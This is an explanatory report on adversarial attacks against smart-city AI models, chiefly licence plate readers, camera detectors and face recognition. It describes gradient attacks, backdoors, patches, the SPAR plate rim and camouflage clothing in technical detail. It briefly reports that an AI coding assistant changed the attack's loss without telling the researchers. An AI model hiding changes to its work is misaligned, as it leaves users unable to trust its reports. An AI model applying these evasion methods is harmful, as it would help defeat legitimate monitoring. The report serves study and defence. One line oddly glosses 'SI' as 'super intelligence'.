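# Adversarial attacks on smart-city AI systems

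## What are the five attacks, and which city systems use the models they target?

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning system is an attempt to make its model give wrong answers or to extract information from it that the owner meant to keep private. A smart city gathers data from sensors in its streets, buildings and utility networks and uses software to help run services. Much of that software now contains models trained on examples to read number plates, compare faces, predict congestion and estimate how much electricity a district will need in the next hour.

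The five kinds of attack on such models that most concern cities are evasion, backdoors, model extraction, membership inference and model inversion. The field that studies them, adversarial machine learning, is older than most smart-city projects. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the reference taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace evasion to a 1988 paper and to studies of spam filters from 2004. They report more than 11,000 papers in the field since 2021, as of July 2024.

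### A plate reader as the running example

An automatic licence plate reader (ALPR) is a camera system that reads and logs the plates of passing vehicles. In a typical design, the camera photographs each vehicle, one model finds the plate in the picture, and a second model converts the plate image into letters and digits. Ordinary software stores the text with the time and place, and may compare it with a list of stolen or wanted vehicles.

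A model here is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its input is the picture, stored as a grid of brightness values. The character-reading model outputs a confidence score for every possible character at each position on the plate. If the third character is an 8, a good model might give 0.91 to "8", 0.06 to "B" and 0.03 to all the others combined, and the system would log an 8. The scores at each position add up to one and look like probabilities, but a model can give 0.99 to a wrong character.

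Training sets the parameters. They start out more or less random, and the developer supplies a large collection of plate photographs, each with a label that gives the correct text. For each photograph a formula called the loss condenses the gap between the model's scores and the correct answer into one number, high for a bad reading and low for a good one. The training program then computes the gradient, a list that shows for every parameter how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly. It moves each parameter a small step the other way and goes on to the next photographs. If θ stands for the parameters, x for the photograph, y for the correct text, L for the loss and η for the size of the step, each round computes

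new θ = θ − η × (gradient of L(θ, x, y) with respect to θ)

After training, the developer usually freezes the parameters θ and installs the model in cameras or on a server, where the input x changes with every car. Some operators later retrain the model on new pictures, which gives outsiders another chance to influence what it learns. Vassilev and colleagues describe three real cases of tampering with training data, against a Microsoft chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal. In all three, the attackers relied on such updates.

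The gradient is useful to an attacker too. Someone who has the parameters can hold θ fixed and compute how the loss changes with each pixel of the picture. Shifting the pixels in the direction that raises the loss produces an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose to make a model err. Written out, the attacker looks for the change δ that

makes L(θ, x + δ, y) as large as possible, while the size of δ stays at or below ε

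Here ε is the attack budget, the limit on how much the attacker may change. For a digital image, it may limit the change in each pixel's brightness to an amount too small for a person to notice. For a sticker on a car, it is more naturally the sticker's area, and for a traffic-counting system, it may be the number of fake vehicles the attacker may add. Two research groups independently found gradient methods of this kind in 2013.

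### The five attacks defined

| Attack | Definition | Stage attacked | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Changing what a trained model receives as input so that it gives a wrong output | After training | Control over the input, and usually some knowledge of the model or of a similar one | A misread plate, or a car that the system never logs |
| Backdoor | Hidden behaviour planted in a model, which otherwise works normally until a trigger appears | Training or supply; the trigger comes later | Influence over the training data, the training code or the model file, and a way to present the trigger | An error on demand |
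| Model extraction | Building a working copy of a model from its answers or from the device that runs it | After training | The ability to send the model inputs and see its answers, or access to the device | A free copy, and a test bench for other attacks |
| Membership inference | Finding out whether a given person's record was in the data behind a model or a published statistic | After training or publication | The record in question, and the model's answers or the statistic | A yes or no about one person |
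| Model inversion | Reconstructing private inputs or attributes from a model's outputs, parameters or updates | Usually after training; during it where devices share updates | Those outputs, parameters or updates | An approximate face, a journey, a household's habits |

The "updates" in the last row are the model updates used in federated learning, a form of training in which devices send only these updates to a server and keep their data.

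Evasion and backdoor attacks make a model produce wrong outputs. The plate reader logs the wrong text or none, and an operator who compares readings with photographs might notice. Extraction, membership inference and inversion attacks reveal confidential information. The plate reader keeps reading plates correctly during these attacks, so accuracy tests won't detect the leak.

Evasion and a triggered backdoor can look identical to a bystander. Both might involve a sticker on a bumper and a wrong entry in the log. Evasion exploits a weakness that the model acquired by accident during honest training, whereas a backdoor is a weakness that someone planted, choosing the trigger (the pattern or event that activates it). Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input, though they note that an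 attacker could also use the training code when a city or its supplier outsources the training. Needing control of both makes a backdoor harder to mount than evasion, but once in place it is more dependable, because the attacker no longer has to search for a pattern that works.

The attacks on secrets can also help an attacker carry out the attacks on behaviour. An attacker who has extracted a copy of a model can use the copy's gradients to prepare an adversarial example, then try it on the original. Researchers call an imitation trained for this purpose a surrogate, and they say an attack transfers when it is prepared on one model and succeeds against another.

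### What the attacker knows

An attack is white-box if the attacker knows the model's parameters and black-box otherwise. NIST defines white-box more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data and the model's design as well. Researchers call attacks between the two grey-box, for instance when the attacker knows the network's design but not its parameters.

White-box attackers are often unrealistic, but researchers study them because they represent the worst case, and because a defence still fails if only a well-informed attacker can beat it. The strictest version is the adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence.

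An attacker without the model's parameters can still estimate the gradient if the system returns confidence scores, by repeatedly changing the input slightly and checking whether the score for the right answer falls. If the system returns only its final answer, the search is slower but still possible. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. They call black-box attacks the most practical kind because these use only the interfaces open to ordinary users.

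That judgement fits a commercial cloud service, where anyone with an account can send a thousand pictures in an afternoon, but it fits a roadside camera less well. A driver who passes an ALPR learns neither the reading nor the score, and would have to pass it a thousand times to make a thousand queries. The "black-box" attacker in a paper therefore often has far better access than a member of the public has to a city's system. An attacker can also have more access than the term implies, since someone who gets hold of a camera of the same make may be able to recover the model from it.

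Attack labels in the literature also need checking. *Developing Future Human-Centered Smart Cities* (Ahmad, Maabreh and colleagues, 2020) labels one smart-meter study as black-box in a summary of attacks on city applications. But it describes the attacker as having full knowledge of both the model and the detector that guards it, which makes the attack white-box by either definition above.

### Where the grouping comes from

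The list of five attacks also comes from the survey by Ahmad and colleagues, revised in 2021. They name six threats to the models in a smart city: adversarial examples, model extraction, backdooring, trojans, membership inference and model inversion. They describe a trojan as a change to a model's parameters that leaves its structure and everyday performance intact but produces the attacker's chosen answer when a trigger appears. This is a backdoor that enters through the model file, and the NIST glossary likewise lists "trojan" as a term that people use interchangeably with "backdoor pattern", so this report counts the two as one attack, which leaves five.

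Ahmad and colleagues then add several more names, of which data poisoning matters most. Poisoning means tampering with the data a model learns from. An attacker can use it to plant a backdoor or, more crudely, to make the model worse. In one experiment they report, on about 17,000 records of healthy and sick people, bad data in 30% of the training set cut a classifier's accuracy by about 28%. They consider cities exposed because transport, pollution and energy services often rely on crowdsensing, which collects readings from residents' own devices.

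The survey is valuable as an overview of the research, but it is weaker evidence about real cities than its tone suggests. Ahmad and colleagues call these attacks "very common in smart city applications", but many of the 17 incidents from 2016 to 2021 that open their discussion were accidents. For example, a Tesla failed to tell the white side of a truck from the sky, and a guide robot fell off an escalator in a Chinese shopping mall. Most of the deliberate attacks were demonstrations by researchers, and none of the 17 incidents was an attack on a system that a city runs.

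NIST's 2025 taxonomy (AI 100-2 E2025), by Vassilev and colleagues, first sorts attacks by the attacker's goal: availability breakdown, integrity violation or privacy compromise. It then sorts them by the stage of learning and by what the attacker can control and know. The two sets of terms correspond as follows.

| Term used here | In Ahmad and colleagues | In Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
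| Evasion | Adversarial attacks and evasion attacks, under separate headings | Integrity; evasion |
| Backdoor | Backdooring and trojan attacks, as separate items | Integrity; backdoor poisoning, with some forms under model poisoning |
| Model extraction | Model stealing, or model extraction | Privacy; model extraction |
| Membership inference | The same | Privacy; membership inference |
| Model inversion | The same | Privacy; part of data reconstruction |

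The NIST scheme classes extraction as a privacy attack because the field uses "privacy" for the confidentiality of the model as well as that of the people in the data. NIST defines model inversion more narrowly than this report does. Its definition covers reconstructing a typical member of a class, such as an image that resembles the training pictures of one person, and Vassilev and colleagues state that this does not directly recover the training data. They use "data reconstruction" for recovering actual records and "attribute inference" for inferring one sensitive trait of a person whose other details the attacker already knows. This report counts all three as model inversion.

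The list of five also omits some attacks in the NIST scheme. It has no attacks on availability. Vassilev and colleagues include in that category poisoning that ruins a model's general accuracy, and energy-latency attacks, which use inputs that make a model take far more time and electricity than normal. The list also leaves out property inference, which reveals a fact about the training set as a whole, such as the share of people in it with a certain characteristic.

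Each attack in the 2025 edition has a code, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion, which a city could cite in a contract. NIST's publication record for the report by Vassilev and colleagues lists an error on page x, where the index of those codes begins, so a buyer should check a code against the body of the text.

On 9 November 2026, NIST released *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft successor to the 2025 edition, and it is taking comments until 18 December. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on "Agentic SI Systems", meaning super intelligence (SI) software that takes actions by itself, and points to a new index of attacks on such systems. These systems are very different from a camera that reads plates. The 2025 edition, the latest in final form, remains the closer fit for most of the models in this subject because it gives a full chapter to predictive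 models.

### What the models do in city systems

An automatic license plate recognition (ALPR) model turns a picture of a license plate into text. The driver has the most control over what the camera photographs and also the most reason to interfere.

Video analytics software finds people, vehicles and objects in camera footage, follows them from frame to frame, and counts them or raises an alarm. One branch of it, person re-identification, matches pedestrians across several cameras by appearance, without needing to know who they are. A face recognition model turns a face into a long list of numbers, and is trained to produce similar lists for two pictures of the same person. The system compares a new list with stored ones and reports a match when the distance falls below a threshold that the operator sets. Ahmad and colleagues include a black-box attack on re-identification in their summary,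 but it was tested in the laboratory on three public image collections, not on a live camera network.

Adaptive signal control uses vehicle counts and queue lengths from road sensors, cameras or the vehicles themselves to decide which approach gets a green light and for how long. Versions that use machine learning commonly train the model by reinforcement learning, in which it tries out timings, usually in a simulator, and receives a reward when waiting times fall. Many traffic lights follow fixed timetables or hand-written rules, so they have no machine-learning model to attack. Traffic forecasting is a separate task in which a model predicts speeds or flows on each road from recent readings. Its output is a quantity, so an attack can succeed to different degrees, for example by making a forecast 5% or 50% wrong.

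Smart meters record a household's electricity use at short intervals. Utilities run models on the readings to forecast demand and flag theft or faults. The models can also estimate which appliances are running. The readings show when people get up, go out and go on holiday, so attacks that expose private data matter here at least as much as evasion.

Power companies use models to forecast load and to spot measurements that do not fit with the rest. Water utilities use models to check pressure, flow and tank levels for signs of leaks, failing pumps or intruders. Ahmad and colleagues describe a black-box study of load forecasting that examined how false data could lead to households being cut off to protect the grid and to higher generating costs. Such attacks are more constrained than attacks on images, because pressure and flow in a pipe must agree with each other, while a pixel can take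 almost any value. Vassilev and colleagues report the same difficulty for network traffic, where methods borrowed from image attacks produce examples that could not occur in reality.

### Attacks on models and ordinary break-ins

Someone who wants a city to have no record of a car could alter the plate's appearance so that the model misreads it, or log in to the server with a stolen password and delete the entry. Only the first is an attack on a model. Vassilev and colleagues make the same distinction and leave attacks on the platforms that host a model to traditional cybersecurity.

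Writers on smart cities often blur the distinction between attacking an AI model and hacking the system that uses it. Ahmad and colleagues imagine an "adversarial attacker" who switches off a self-driving car on a motorway and demands money to restart it. As described, this is extortion using a hacked car, and it need not involve the car's models.

The remedies differ as well. An administrator can fix a conventional security flaw by changing a password or installing corrected software. A model that misreads a certain pattern has no faulty line of code to correct, and retraining may only move the weakness elsewhere. Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues write that no comparable proofs exist for the widely used learning algorithms, and that engineers adopt many defences because they appear to work.

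Whether an attack counts as adversarial doesn't depend on how mathematically sophisticated it is. Mud on a number plate changes what the model receives, so it is evasion by the definition above. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing any gradients.

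An attacker may break into a system before attacking its model. An intruder who copies the model file gains white-box knowledge, and one who reaches the training data can plant a backdoor in the model. Sending false readings from a pumping station usually requires access to the sensor or its connection. The word "backdoor" can be confusing because in ordinary security it means a hidden way to log in to a device, which a camera can have even if its model is sound.

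## How can a printed pattern hide a car, a number plate or a person from a city camera?

A printed pattern acts on the models that process a camera's footage, so a person watching the screen can still see a car wrapped in one. The first model is usually a detector, which draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a confidence score. The software ignores boxes that score below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the pattern lowers the score of a person's box to 0.4, the software doesn't log the person. With a number plate, the attacker can target either the detector that finds the plate or the second model that reads it.

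An attacker who will settle for any wrong answer is attempting disruption, and raises the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) for the right answer y as far as the attack budget ε allows. An attacker attempting impersonation picks a particular wrong answer z, such as another car's plate number, and looks for the change that

makes L(θ, x + δ, z) as small as possible, while the size of δ stays at or below ε

Impersonation is harder, because only one output counts as success.

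### Why many small changes add up

A model can react strongly to a change that nobody would notice because a picture contains so many numbers. The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Take a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, which gives 10,000 inputs, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative, and the attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.02. That is about five of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one. Each pixel moves the score by only 0.0002 on average, but all of them push the same way:

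10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2

If the model converts scores to confidence with the standard logistic formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), a shift of 2 that lowers the score from 1 to −1 reduces the confidence from 73% to 27%.

Random noise of the same strength barely shifts the model's output, because the effects of individual pixels mostly cancel out. With 10,000 pixels and every weight at 0.01 in size, noise of 0.02 per pixel typically shifts the output by √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.02, a hundredth of the shift an attacker can produce. A camera system can therefore work despite grain and drizzle and still fail when an attacker changes each pixel by no more than they do.

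Many neural networks respond almost linearly to small changes in their input, though they are not linear overall. Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, credit Ian Goodfellow and colleagues with showing that attacks exploit this. An attacker uses the gradient, in place of a linear model's weights, to find the direction in which to change each pixel.

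Because the network is only roughly linear, the gradient shifts as the picture changes, and one big step may miss. Attackers usually take a series of small ones, a method called projected gradient descent. At each step the program computes

new x = clip( x + α × sign of the gradient of L(θ, x, y) with respect to x )

where α is the step size. The clip operation is the "projection": it pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value and keeps brightness between 0 and 1. With ε at 0.02 and α at 0.005, a pixel can reach its limit in four steps, and later steps let it reverse if the gradient has changed sign. For impersonation the program uses z in place of y and subtracts the step.

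### From altered pixels to printed patterns

This method assumes that the attacker can edit the picture after the camera takes it and before the model receives it. RAND, an American research organisation, considers this impractical because an attacker is unlikely to be able to inject noise into a remote sensor.

An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern, computed against a model, that causes errors when it appears in a camera's view. The attacker leaves most of the scene unchanged but can use any colours within a small area. Tom Brown and colleagues introduced patches in 2017 against models that name the main object in a picture, and by 2019 other researchers had extended them to detectors.

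A patch on a street has to work from distances and angles that the attacker cannot choose, in whatever light there is. So the attacker trains it over many views at once, a method called expectation over transformation. If p is the patch, v a randomly chosen view, and A(x, p, v) the photograph x with the patch pasted in as it would look from that view, the attacker looks for the p that

makes the average of L(θ, A(x, p, v), y), over many photographs and views, as large as possible

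In each round the program pastes the patch into a batch of photographs, with random changes in size, rotation and brightness, and runs the model on the results. It then traces the gradient back through the pasting step to the patch's pixels and adjusts those instead of the model's parameters, which ordinary training would change. The random changes help the patch work from many viewpoints, but a patch that does so is rarely the best one for any single viewpoint.

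### SPAR, a printed rim around a number plate

The most fully documented recent attack on a plate reader is SPAR, the Street-legal Physical Adversarial Rim, which Kalidasu and Ganapathy of the University of Texas at Austin described in April 2026. It is a poster mounted behind the plate so that only its border shows. They attacked fast-alpr, an open-source plate reader. Its detector, from the popular open-source YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, crops the picture to the plate and passes only that crop to the reading model.

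The researchers photographed one car 300 times, by day, in the evening and at night, in several urban and suburban places. One person marked the four corners of the plate in every picture, taking under three seconds for each picture. They used 240 of the pictures for training and held back the other 60 to check progress. The training program used the corners to work out how a flat rim around the plate would look from the camera's position in each photograph, then pasted the rim in.

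A rim faces an obstacle that a sticker on the plate does not. If the detector crops tightly to the plate, the reading model never receives the rim at all. The first part of the loss deals with this:

detection loss = −(overlap between the detector's box and the rim's outline) ÷ (detector's confidence)

The program adjusts the rim to make this number as low as possible. It does so partly by stretching the box until it takes in the whole rim and partly by driving down the confidence. The second part, the reading loss, measures how far the reading model's output is from a false plate number chosen in advance. The third, called total variation, penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels. Smooth areas survive printing better, and the penalty also stops the program from settling on fine speckle that works only on the training photographs. The three combine as

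total loss = (detection loss + reading loss) ÷ 2 + 2.5 × total variation

Kalidasu and Ganapathy made two rims. The disruption rim used a random false number, and the impersonation rim used one that differed from the true number by two characters. A print studio produced them for about $50, and the whole attack cost under $100, excluding testing.

For the main test, they photographed the parked car with a phone from 5 to 50 feet away and up to 20 feet to either side, in four kinds of light. They also photographed it from above with a small drone in full sun. For comparison, they digitally pasted the rims into photographs of the bare plate.

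| Measure | Disruption rim | Impersonation rim |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reads, printed rim, all conditions | down 49.2% | down 39.8% |
| Correct reads, rim pasted in digitally | down 72.5% | down 56.7% |
| Reads as the chosen false number, printed rim, all conditions | not the aim | 13.8% |
| Best result with a printed rim | correct reads down 60.0%, in full sun | chosen false number in 17.8% of pictures, at dusk |
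| Detector's confidence, printed rim | down 17.8% | down 3.2% |

The abstract reports main results of 60% and 18% "under optimal conditions". These figures come from different rims in different light, so no driver could get both at once. The percentages for correct reads are also measured relative to the bare plate, which fast-alpr often failed to find at long range.

With a camera flash at night, the disruption rim made the plate easier to read. Correct reads rose by 35% and failed detections fell by 44.3%. Number plates are retroreflective (they send light back to its source), so under a flash the plate looks bright against a dark background. Kalidasu and Ganapathy think the software struggled mainly to locate the plate in these pictures, and that the rim helped because they had trained it to attract the detector's box. Once the software had the right area, the bright characters were easy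 to read. This was one bad result out of four, but it matters more than that count suggests because roadside plate readers commonly use an infrared flash at night. The researchers list retroreflection and infrared cameras among the problems they leave to later work.

Kalidasu and Ganapathy also retrained the rim with parts of the method removed. Without the total variation penalty, correct reads with the disruption rim nearly doubled and impersonation almost stopped working. Without the perspective correction, correct reads slightly more than doubled and successful impersonations fell by 70.4%. The rims from the full method contain large shapes that look like a "w", a "3", an "M" and pieces of East Asian script. They believe these shapes imitate the features the reading model uses to recognise characters, whereas the speckle in the weaker versions only overloads the model's early layers.

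AI assistants (ChatGPT 5.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet) wrote all the code from high-level instructions and suggested both the perspective correction and the total variation penalty. One of them also made a small adjustment to the loss without telling the researchers. The correction and the penalty were already standard in computer vision, but nobody had combined them in an attack on a plate reader. With this help, such an attack takes much less skill than it used to, and much better assistants are now available.

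The attacker still needs the plate reader's parameters (weights). The weights for fast-alpr are public, but someone would have to steal those for a commercial camera or recover them from a device. Kalidasu and Ganapathy do not claim that their rims would work on another plate, car or plate reader.

A camera can also photograph a passing car several times, so halving the accuracy on single pictures falls far short of hiding the car. Suppose a system reads 90% of pictures correctly without the rim, and a cut of 49.2% lowers that to about 46%. If the camera takes five pictures and the errors are independent, the system has a 95% chance of reading at least one correctly. The true figure would be lower, because errors in successive pictures of the same car are probably correlated and the software still has to pick the right reading out of five.

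### Patterns on the plate itself

Older attacks changed the plate's face and reported higher success. *RoLMA* (Zha, Meng and colleagues, 2019) fitted LED lamps into a plate frame to cast computed spots of light on the characters. On physical plates, 91.43% of its attacks succeeded against HyperLPR, an open-source plate reader whose parameters the researchers had. About 94% of the people they asked could still read the plates, and most took the spots for natural light. The success rate was higher than SPAR's 13.8% partly because RoLMA could alter the characters themselves, and partly because SPAR's test was harsher, with long distances and a flash.

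Purnekar (2026) has proposed demonstrating a printed pattern that changes only the number plate's brightness, not its colours, and stays off the digits so that people can read them.

Benn Jordan, a YouTuber, brought the idea to a wide audience. The Decoder's *YouTuber draws attention to AI-powered mass vehicle surveillance in the U.S* describes patterns that Jordan's own model generates for the surface of a plate. People can still read the plate, but software such as YOLOv8 or OpenALPR misreads it or fails to find it. The article gives no success rate, so the result is hard to compare with the others. Jordan also suggested that a suitable plate holder might have the same effect without altering the plate. SPAR comes close to testing that suggestion, with modest results.

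Attackers can also use digital number plates, which replace stamped metal with an internet-connected electronic-paper screen and are already on sale to motorists and fleet operators. In *CIAplates*, Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues (2026) made such a plate display adversarial patterns covering less than 6.2% of its area. They report successful attacks, on a test bench and in real-world conditions, against OpenALPR, the commercial service Plate Recognizer, and Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model that interprets both images and text. Unlike a printed pattern, a screen can show a clean plate to a police officer and an altered one to a camera. Asavisanu and colleagues also conclude that countermeasures are practical.

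### Wrapping a whole car

Cameras can still identify a car by its appearance when its plate is hidden. Flock Safety, an American camera company, states on its product page that its cameras record make, colour and body type as well as plates, according to Motor1's *Woman Notices Flock Cameras. Then She Does Something Drastic*. Schneier's *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* cites a 2024 company presentation on a "Vehicle Fingerprint" that lets officers search by decals, bumper stickers and roof racks when they lack a full plate number. To stay out of such a database, a driver would have to stop the camera from registering a vehicle at all.

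Bill Swearingen, a security specialist in Kansas City, has tried to design patterns that hide objects from cameras in a project called noRecognition. His program paints a pattern, tests it against detection software, and uses reinforcement learning to adjust it if the software still finds the object. He told reporters in August 2026 that he had run about 31 million tests. These tests were digital, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), so the total doesn't show how well the patterns work on a street.

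The street test involved a 2009 Toyota Yaris, a Flock camera and the YouTube channel Donut Media. Before the video came out, TechSpot reported that Swearingen had told TechCrunch, "We proved it was effective." The results in the video were more mixed. According to the car-news site Carscoops, the camera was over 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. Swearingen said that the camera saves no photograph when its confidence is below 75%, so the pattern had to bring it below that level. With the bodywork wrapped, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to make no difference. The team then covered the windows as well, and the camera failed to trigger.

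It is hard to tell from the Yaris test how much the pattern contributed. Covering the windows removes one of a car's most recognisable features, and a plain wrap over the same glass might have worked just as well. Carscoops mentions no such comparison. Swearingen's digital tests of clothing do include one. They compare each patterned garment with a solid black one of the same size and count only the difference, according to hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a blog post about the project. A similar control for the Yaris would have been easy to add. Without it, the test shows only that one car, with its windows covered so that the driver couldn't see out, escaped one camera.

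In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) wrapped a Peugeot 307 in a pattern computed for a different model of car. They stretched the pattern section by section to fit, enlarged it with image-sharpening software, and measured how far its colours were from those a printer can produce. They photographed the car outdoors from all sides and from a rooftop, then ran several widely used detectors on the pictures. The camouflage had a measurable effect, but a much weaker one than in simulation. They attribute the difference to losses in transferring the pattern, interference from the surroundings, and the robustness of the detectors. Most earlier tests of fully covered vehicles had used scale models, so published success rates probably overstate how well car camouflage works.

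### Clothing and glasses

Patterns that hide people have a longer history. In April 2019, engineers at KU Leuven in Belgium published a colourful printed patch to hang around the neck. Tangermann (2019), in *This colourful picture is like an invisibility cloak for AI*, reported that it made the wearer invisible to automatic surveillance cameras. Later measurements suggest that this overstates the result. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, compared the patch with their own pattern by pasting both onto people in a standard set of pedestrian photographs. The table shows the share of detected people who disappeared from each detector's output.

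| Detector | KU Leuven patch (2019) | Pattern by Long and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 34.6% | 54.4% |
| YOLOv5 | 31.4% | 49.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 29.7% | 46.8% |
| DETR | 25.2% | 38.4% |

Six years of work raised the success rate by about half, but the detectors still found roughly half the people or more. All four detectors date from 2020 or earlier. Both patterns did worst against DETR, which uses the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Attacks developed against older designs tend to transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors.

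Long and colleagues printed their pattern on a T-shirt under a dye that is black when cool and turns clear at about 30 °C. Heating pads in the fabric reveal the pattern within 50 seconds and disturb infrared cameras. In physical tests in a lift, a room, a shopping mall and a street, the shirt worked more than 80% of the time. This was much better than the digital results in visible light, perhaps partly because they made shirts only from the ten patterns that had done best digitally. In all these places they used their own camera and detectors, not the building's or the city's. They report that the shirt works at viewing angles within 35 degrees, but beyond 30 metres the pattern became too small and blurred to affect detection in visible light.

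The artist Simon Weckert has made a flowery shirt designed to fool newer versions of YOLO. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes standing in front of Weckert's camera and watching the "PERSON" box vanish when he held up the shirt and return when he lowered it. The shirt worked on a physical camera, but under conditions that Weckert controlled. On a street, the fabric folds and turns during the many seconds a person takes to walk past, and an operator may need only one frame in which the person is detected.

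None of this clothing alters the face. A face recognition system normally crops the picture to the face first, so a pattern on the chest never reaches the model that compares identities. That model turns the face into a list of numbers, which the system compares with stored lists. To avoid a match, an attacker has to change the face area enough to move its list further from the stored one than the operator's threshold allows. Impersonating someone requires bringing the list close to that person's.

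In 2016 Mahmood Sharif and colleagues used printed spectacle frames to make facial recognition miss the wearer or mistake them for someone else. They had full knowledge of the models they attacked, and stronger models have since replaced those. Koebler writes that AI surveillance has improved so much that many older anti-surveillance designs no longer work. Manufacturers still sell clothing said to confuse facial recognition. Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, worries that it is "mostly security theater", because nobody has tested it seriously and a new version of the recognition software could undo any effect it has.

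### Do the patterns transfer to closed commercial systems?

A driver or pedestrian rarely knows which model a city's camera runs. Attackers therefore usually design the pattern against several open models at once, maximising the average of their losses, in the hope that a pattern that defeats all of them will also defeat the unknown one. This is plausible because models trained on similar pictures rely on similar features.

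Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that he can beat any single model he has tested but is still searching for one pattern that works across many. News reports credited noRecognition with defeating all 11 open-source models he tried. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) took this to mean that the patterns also work on Flock cameras, Axon body cameras and devices running the face-search system Clearview AI, but the tests don't show that. The 11 models listed by hamradio.my are five person detectors, four face detectors and two face recognition models, with no plate reader among them.

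One of the person detectors on that list comes from the firmware of a commercial surveillance camera, so the attacker did not have to guess at that model. A full-coverage garment pattern hid the wearer from it in 148 of 240 digital trials (61.7%). In the one filmed test on a working Flock camera, the wrap failed when it covered only the bodywork.

Asavisanu and colleagues provide the other direct evidence on commercial products. Their attacks on OpenALPR and Plate Recognizer mean that a supplier cannot safely rely on secrecy. Kalidasu and Ganapathy did not test their rim on commercial systems or release their software, because they wanted to avoid enabling real harm. Weckert designed his shirt in response to police cameras at Kottbusser Tor in Berlin, but he cannot say whether it works on them because the police have not disclosed what software they use.

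Closed systems also change. Weckert plans a new pattern for every new version of YOLO. Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns private so that camera makers cannot train their models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking how well they work. Someone relying on a pattern cannot tell when it stops working, because an update to a roadside camera is not visible from the pavement. On present evidence, a well-prepared attacker can probably degrade some commercial plate readers, but nobody has shown that an ordinary driver or pedestrian can depend on a printed pattern to stay out of a city's records.

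### Protection from surveillance or obstruction of policing?

The makers of these patterns mostly describe them as self-defence. Swearingen says he wants to let people "opt out of being tracked", and he felt uneasy about attending a protest where cameras might follow the participants. OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) quotes Clare Garvie of New York University's Policing Project, who objects that the stored readings let police look back at where anyone was at any time, including trips to the doctor or a child's daycare. Drivers can't turn the tracking off and can hardly avoid public roads.

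Critics also point to mistakes the cameras make when no one is attacking them. Jalopnik cites a Los Angeles police audit in which 32% of stolen-car alerts from Flock cameras were false, and a report from Roseville, California, that its cameras read only 29% of plates correctly. Jordan describes how police held a family at gunpoint after a plate-reading error, for which the family later received a $1.9 million settlement.

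Police leaders answer that the cameras help them find stolen vehicles and missing people, and OPB mentions a preliminary study suggesting that the cameras deter car theft. A pattern that hides a protester's car works just as well on a kidnapper's. Zha and colleagues say their lights could be misused to dodge tolls, get past a list of wanted vehicles, or park at someone else's expense.

The privacy argument is much stronger for disruption, where the software cannot read the plate and the records have a gap, than for impersonation. If the software reads the plate as a different valid number, it may place another driver at the scene without that driver's consent. Both uses also have the drawback of being conspicuous. Carscoops remarks that the wrapped Yaris would be easy to pick out of a line-up of a million cars, so a driver who escapes the software may still attract police attention.

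Plate laws generally regulate what a driver does to the plate. Section 504.945 of the Texas Transportation Code prohibits attached stickers, decals, emblems, other insignia and illuminated devices that interfere with the plate's readability. It also restricts coatings, coverings and protective substances. Kalidasu and Ganapathy read this as ruling out the LED lamps of *RoLMA* and possibly a patch stuck on the plate. Computed patterns on the plate's surface, like Jordan's, also seem to risk breaking the law, although people can still read the characters.

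They argue that their rim is legal because it lies wholly outside the plate. In *United States v. Granado*, the court held that a plate frame is not an "insignia" under the statute. In *United States v. Trevino* and *State of Texas v. Johnson*, the courts held that a frame can be illegal if it covers any of the legible text, which SPAR does not. However, this is two researchers' reading of one state's law, and the cases concerned ordinary frames. A court considering a rim designed to defeat plate readers might ask whether "readability" includes reading by a machine. Rules also differ widely between jurisdictions, so a rim that is lawful in Texas may be an offence elsewhere. If the Texas argument holds, police there would have little ground for stopping a car over its rim, and makers of plate readers would have to build models that withstand it.

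## Do altered road signs and pulsed lights fool vehicles in practice?

In a vehicle, a model finds and identifies signs in the camera's images, other software decides what each sign requires, and a controller steers and brakes. An attack can cause a wrong label from the model, a wrong decision by the system as a whole, or a wrong movement of the vehicle. Most published attacks on road signs demonstrate only a wrong label. A few tests on commercial cars have produced wrong decisions, and the clearest example of a wrong movement so far involves a simulated drone.

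### The stop-sign stickers

In the best-known experiment, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a model classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They attacked two small classifiers that they had built themselves, with full knowledge of both. One recognised 17 common American signs and was 91% accurate on its test images. The other was trained on German signs, with American stop signs swapped in, and was 95.7% accurate.

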